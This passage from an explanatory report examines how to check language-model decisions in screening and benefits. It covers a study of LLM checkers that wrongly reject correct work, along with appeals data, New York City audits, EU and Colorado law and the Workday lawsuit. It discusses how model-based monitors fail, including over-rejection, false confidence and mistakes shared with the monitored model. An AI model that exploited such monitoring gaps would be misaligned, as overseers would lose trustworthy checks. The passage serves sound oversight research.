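| Checker | Correct work rejected, reviews unlabelled (no record → fullest record) | Correct work rejected, each review labelled with its restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Little change |

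When the reviews were unlabelled, the checker's stated reason for about 60% of false rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this reason. An agency could likewise label each payslip with the name of the person it belongs to. With the reviews labelled, about half of the remaining false rejections came from checkers that treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

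A high catch rate therefore isn't enough to recommend a checker. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of adding a detailed record for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. False rejections rise from 195 to 300, and missed errors fall from seven to none. The record is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. In most real systems, far fewer than half of the decisions are wrong. If 5% of the 1,000 are wrong, the record causes about 200 extra false rejections and catches less than one extra error.

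Confidence ratings wouldn't solve this problem for the worst checker. Qwen3-Next's average confidence was 94% when it wrongly rejected correct work and 95% when it rightly accepted it. The records hardly affected the two Claude models, but both come from one company, so the study can't show what makes a checker robust. The errors were also easy to see, and checkers might still miss an error in a long record if it takes searching to find.

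A second model used as a checker may also share the first one's mistakes, as language models from different companies often do when they judge résumés and essays. An operator can measure both problems by running the checker on the labelled sample. The operator should report the share of wrong decisions it catches and the share of right ones it rejects, rather than a single accuracy figure that combines them.

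### Appeals

An affected person often knows something that testing, monitoring and audits cannot find. For example, a claimant might know that the payslip in her file belongs to her brother. She can say so in an appeal, and appeals cost the operator nothing until someone files one.

In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, appeals often succeed but are rarely made. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these denials, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The figures cover decisions by people and by software of all kinds, so they don't measure the accuracy of language models.

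Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals reversed about 9.6% of all denials. The share that should have been reversed could be much higher. It would be 82% if the unappealed denials were as faulty as the appealed ones. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true share is likely lower. Some denials are also reversed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, so the original denial may have been reasonable. An insurer could narrow this range by rechecking a few hundred unappealed denials.

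An operator who sees few appeals may wrongly conclude that there are few mistakes. People can't appeal effectively if they don't know about the decision or, like the NEH grantees, the real reason for it. Others are too ill or busy to appeal, and rejected job applicants usually have no right to. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval, so an operator who learns only from appeals will tend to become more lenient. A lender who learns only from bad loans has the opposite problem and becomes stricter.

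### Outside audits in New York City

An outside auditor has less reason than the operator to overlook a problem. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers in the city from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

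The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it can reveal adverse impact. It can't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job or gives the same résumé the same score twice, so a tool that chose applicants at random would probably pass.

Few employers seem to comply. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked at 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. An employer whose recruiters have the final say can decide that its tool isn't covered, and outsiders can't check that decision.

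Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one potential violation, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, which is unsurprising when candidates rarely know that a tool rejected them. Nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer, and so few audits have been published that it would be hard to find out.

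### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act relies more on human oversight. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which this report calls the operator.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that operators must assign reviewers with the competence, training, authority and support they need.

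These duties address much of what went wrong at the NEH, where the acting chairman saw the errors but deferred to others. Making people aware of automation bias is likely to help less, since warnings and training have done little to reduce it in experiments. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider can supply a clear override button, but only the employer decides how much time a recruiter has to review each file.

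None of this binds operators yet. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

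A private employer could therefore install a screening system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules by not changing its design. That would be difficult with a product that is updated every month, though regulators may have to decide whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay partly on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also relaxes organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so they now only have to take measures to support this understanding. But it lets operators of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. An employer needs such data to calculate adverse impact.

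The objection that testing takes too much work is strongest for small operators. Labeling 600 cases takes 200 hours, which is about seven seconds per case for an agency that decides 100,000 cases but 12 minutes per application for an employer with 1,000. The small employer might do better to read the applications itself. Trade associations or vendors could share tests, but a shared test can't measure how the system handles one employer's instructions and files.

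Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

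The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so if a recruiter approves each rejection with a click, the employer can argue that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, depending on how closely recruiters follow the scores when choosing whom to interview.

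The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on the data protection changes. The changes were still proposals on 17 November, when Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reported a trade union institute's warning that the package would weaken workers' rights. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to their own data to defend their rights at work, which outsiders testing a hiring system can't do.

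### Colorado and the Workday lawsuit

Colorado passed the broadest US state law on automated decisions in 2024. The original act required operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the impact of their systems, tell people about adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried publicly about the burden on companies. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have since revised it. As in Europe, lawmakers changed the rules because of objections about cost, before anyone could measure what effect the rules had.

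US courts can act without a special law because existing bans on discrimination also cover decisions made with software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action from 2023, job seekers claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday sells the software to employers, so the case tests whether a vendor can be liable when its customers reject applicants.

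Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026, federal judge Rita Lin let most of the recent additions to the lawsuit against Workday go ahead. She held that California's law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Many employers already filter on such gaps, so a ruling against Workday on this claim could also affect much simpler software. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

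The court has not decided whether any discrimination took place. Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools look only at qualifications, that it tests them for harm to protected groups, and that they make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". Employers can use an argument similar to that last one to avoid New York's law, since both depend on a person having the final say.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no audit or appeal would obtain, as the NEH case did. But this lawsuit has lasted more than three years without a verdict, and Claims Journal notes that there have been few others, possibly because applicants don't know when software has screened them. The threat of a lawsuit may make vendors more careful, but it doesn't give an operator an error rate to act on.

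### Which checks expose which beliefs

The table lists the checks most likely to expose each of the five mistaken beliefs about language models, and the opposite mistake of excessive distrust.

| Belief | Check most likely to expose it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text given to the model is enough for a decision | Staff label a sample using the full file; appeals bring in missing facts | Facts that neither the file nor the claimant supplies |
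| A few good answers show that the model will do well on all cases | Several hundred labelled cases, with denials and approvals sampled separately | Rare errors, and kinds of case that appear later |
| The model interprets a term as the operator does | Résumés with one requirement removed; labelled cases close to the threshold | Terms that staff also interpret differently |
| The stated reason is the real one | Change the supposed reason, or an irrelevant detail, and run the case again | Influences that the tester doesn't think to vary |
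| A reviewer will catch the errors | Give reviewers cases with known errors; recheck a random sample of final decisions without showing the model's answer | Errors that the second reviewer also makes |
| The model must be worse than the staff | A side-by-side trial, or random assignment with later outcomes | Effects that appear after the trial ends |
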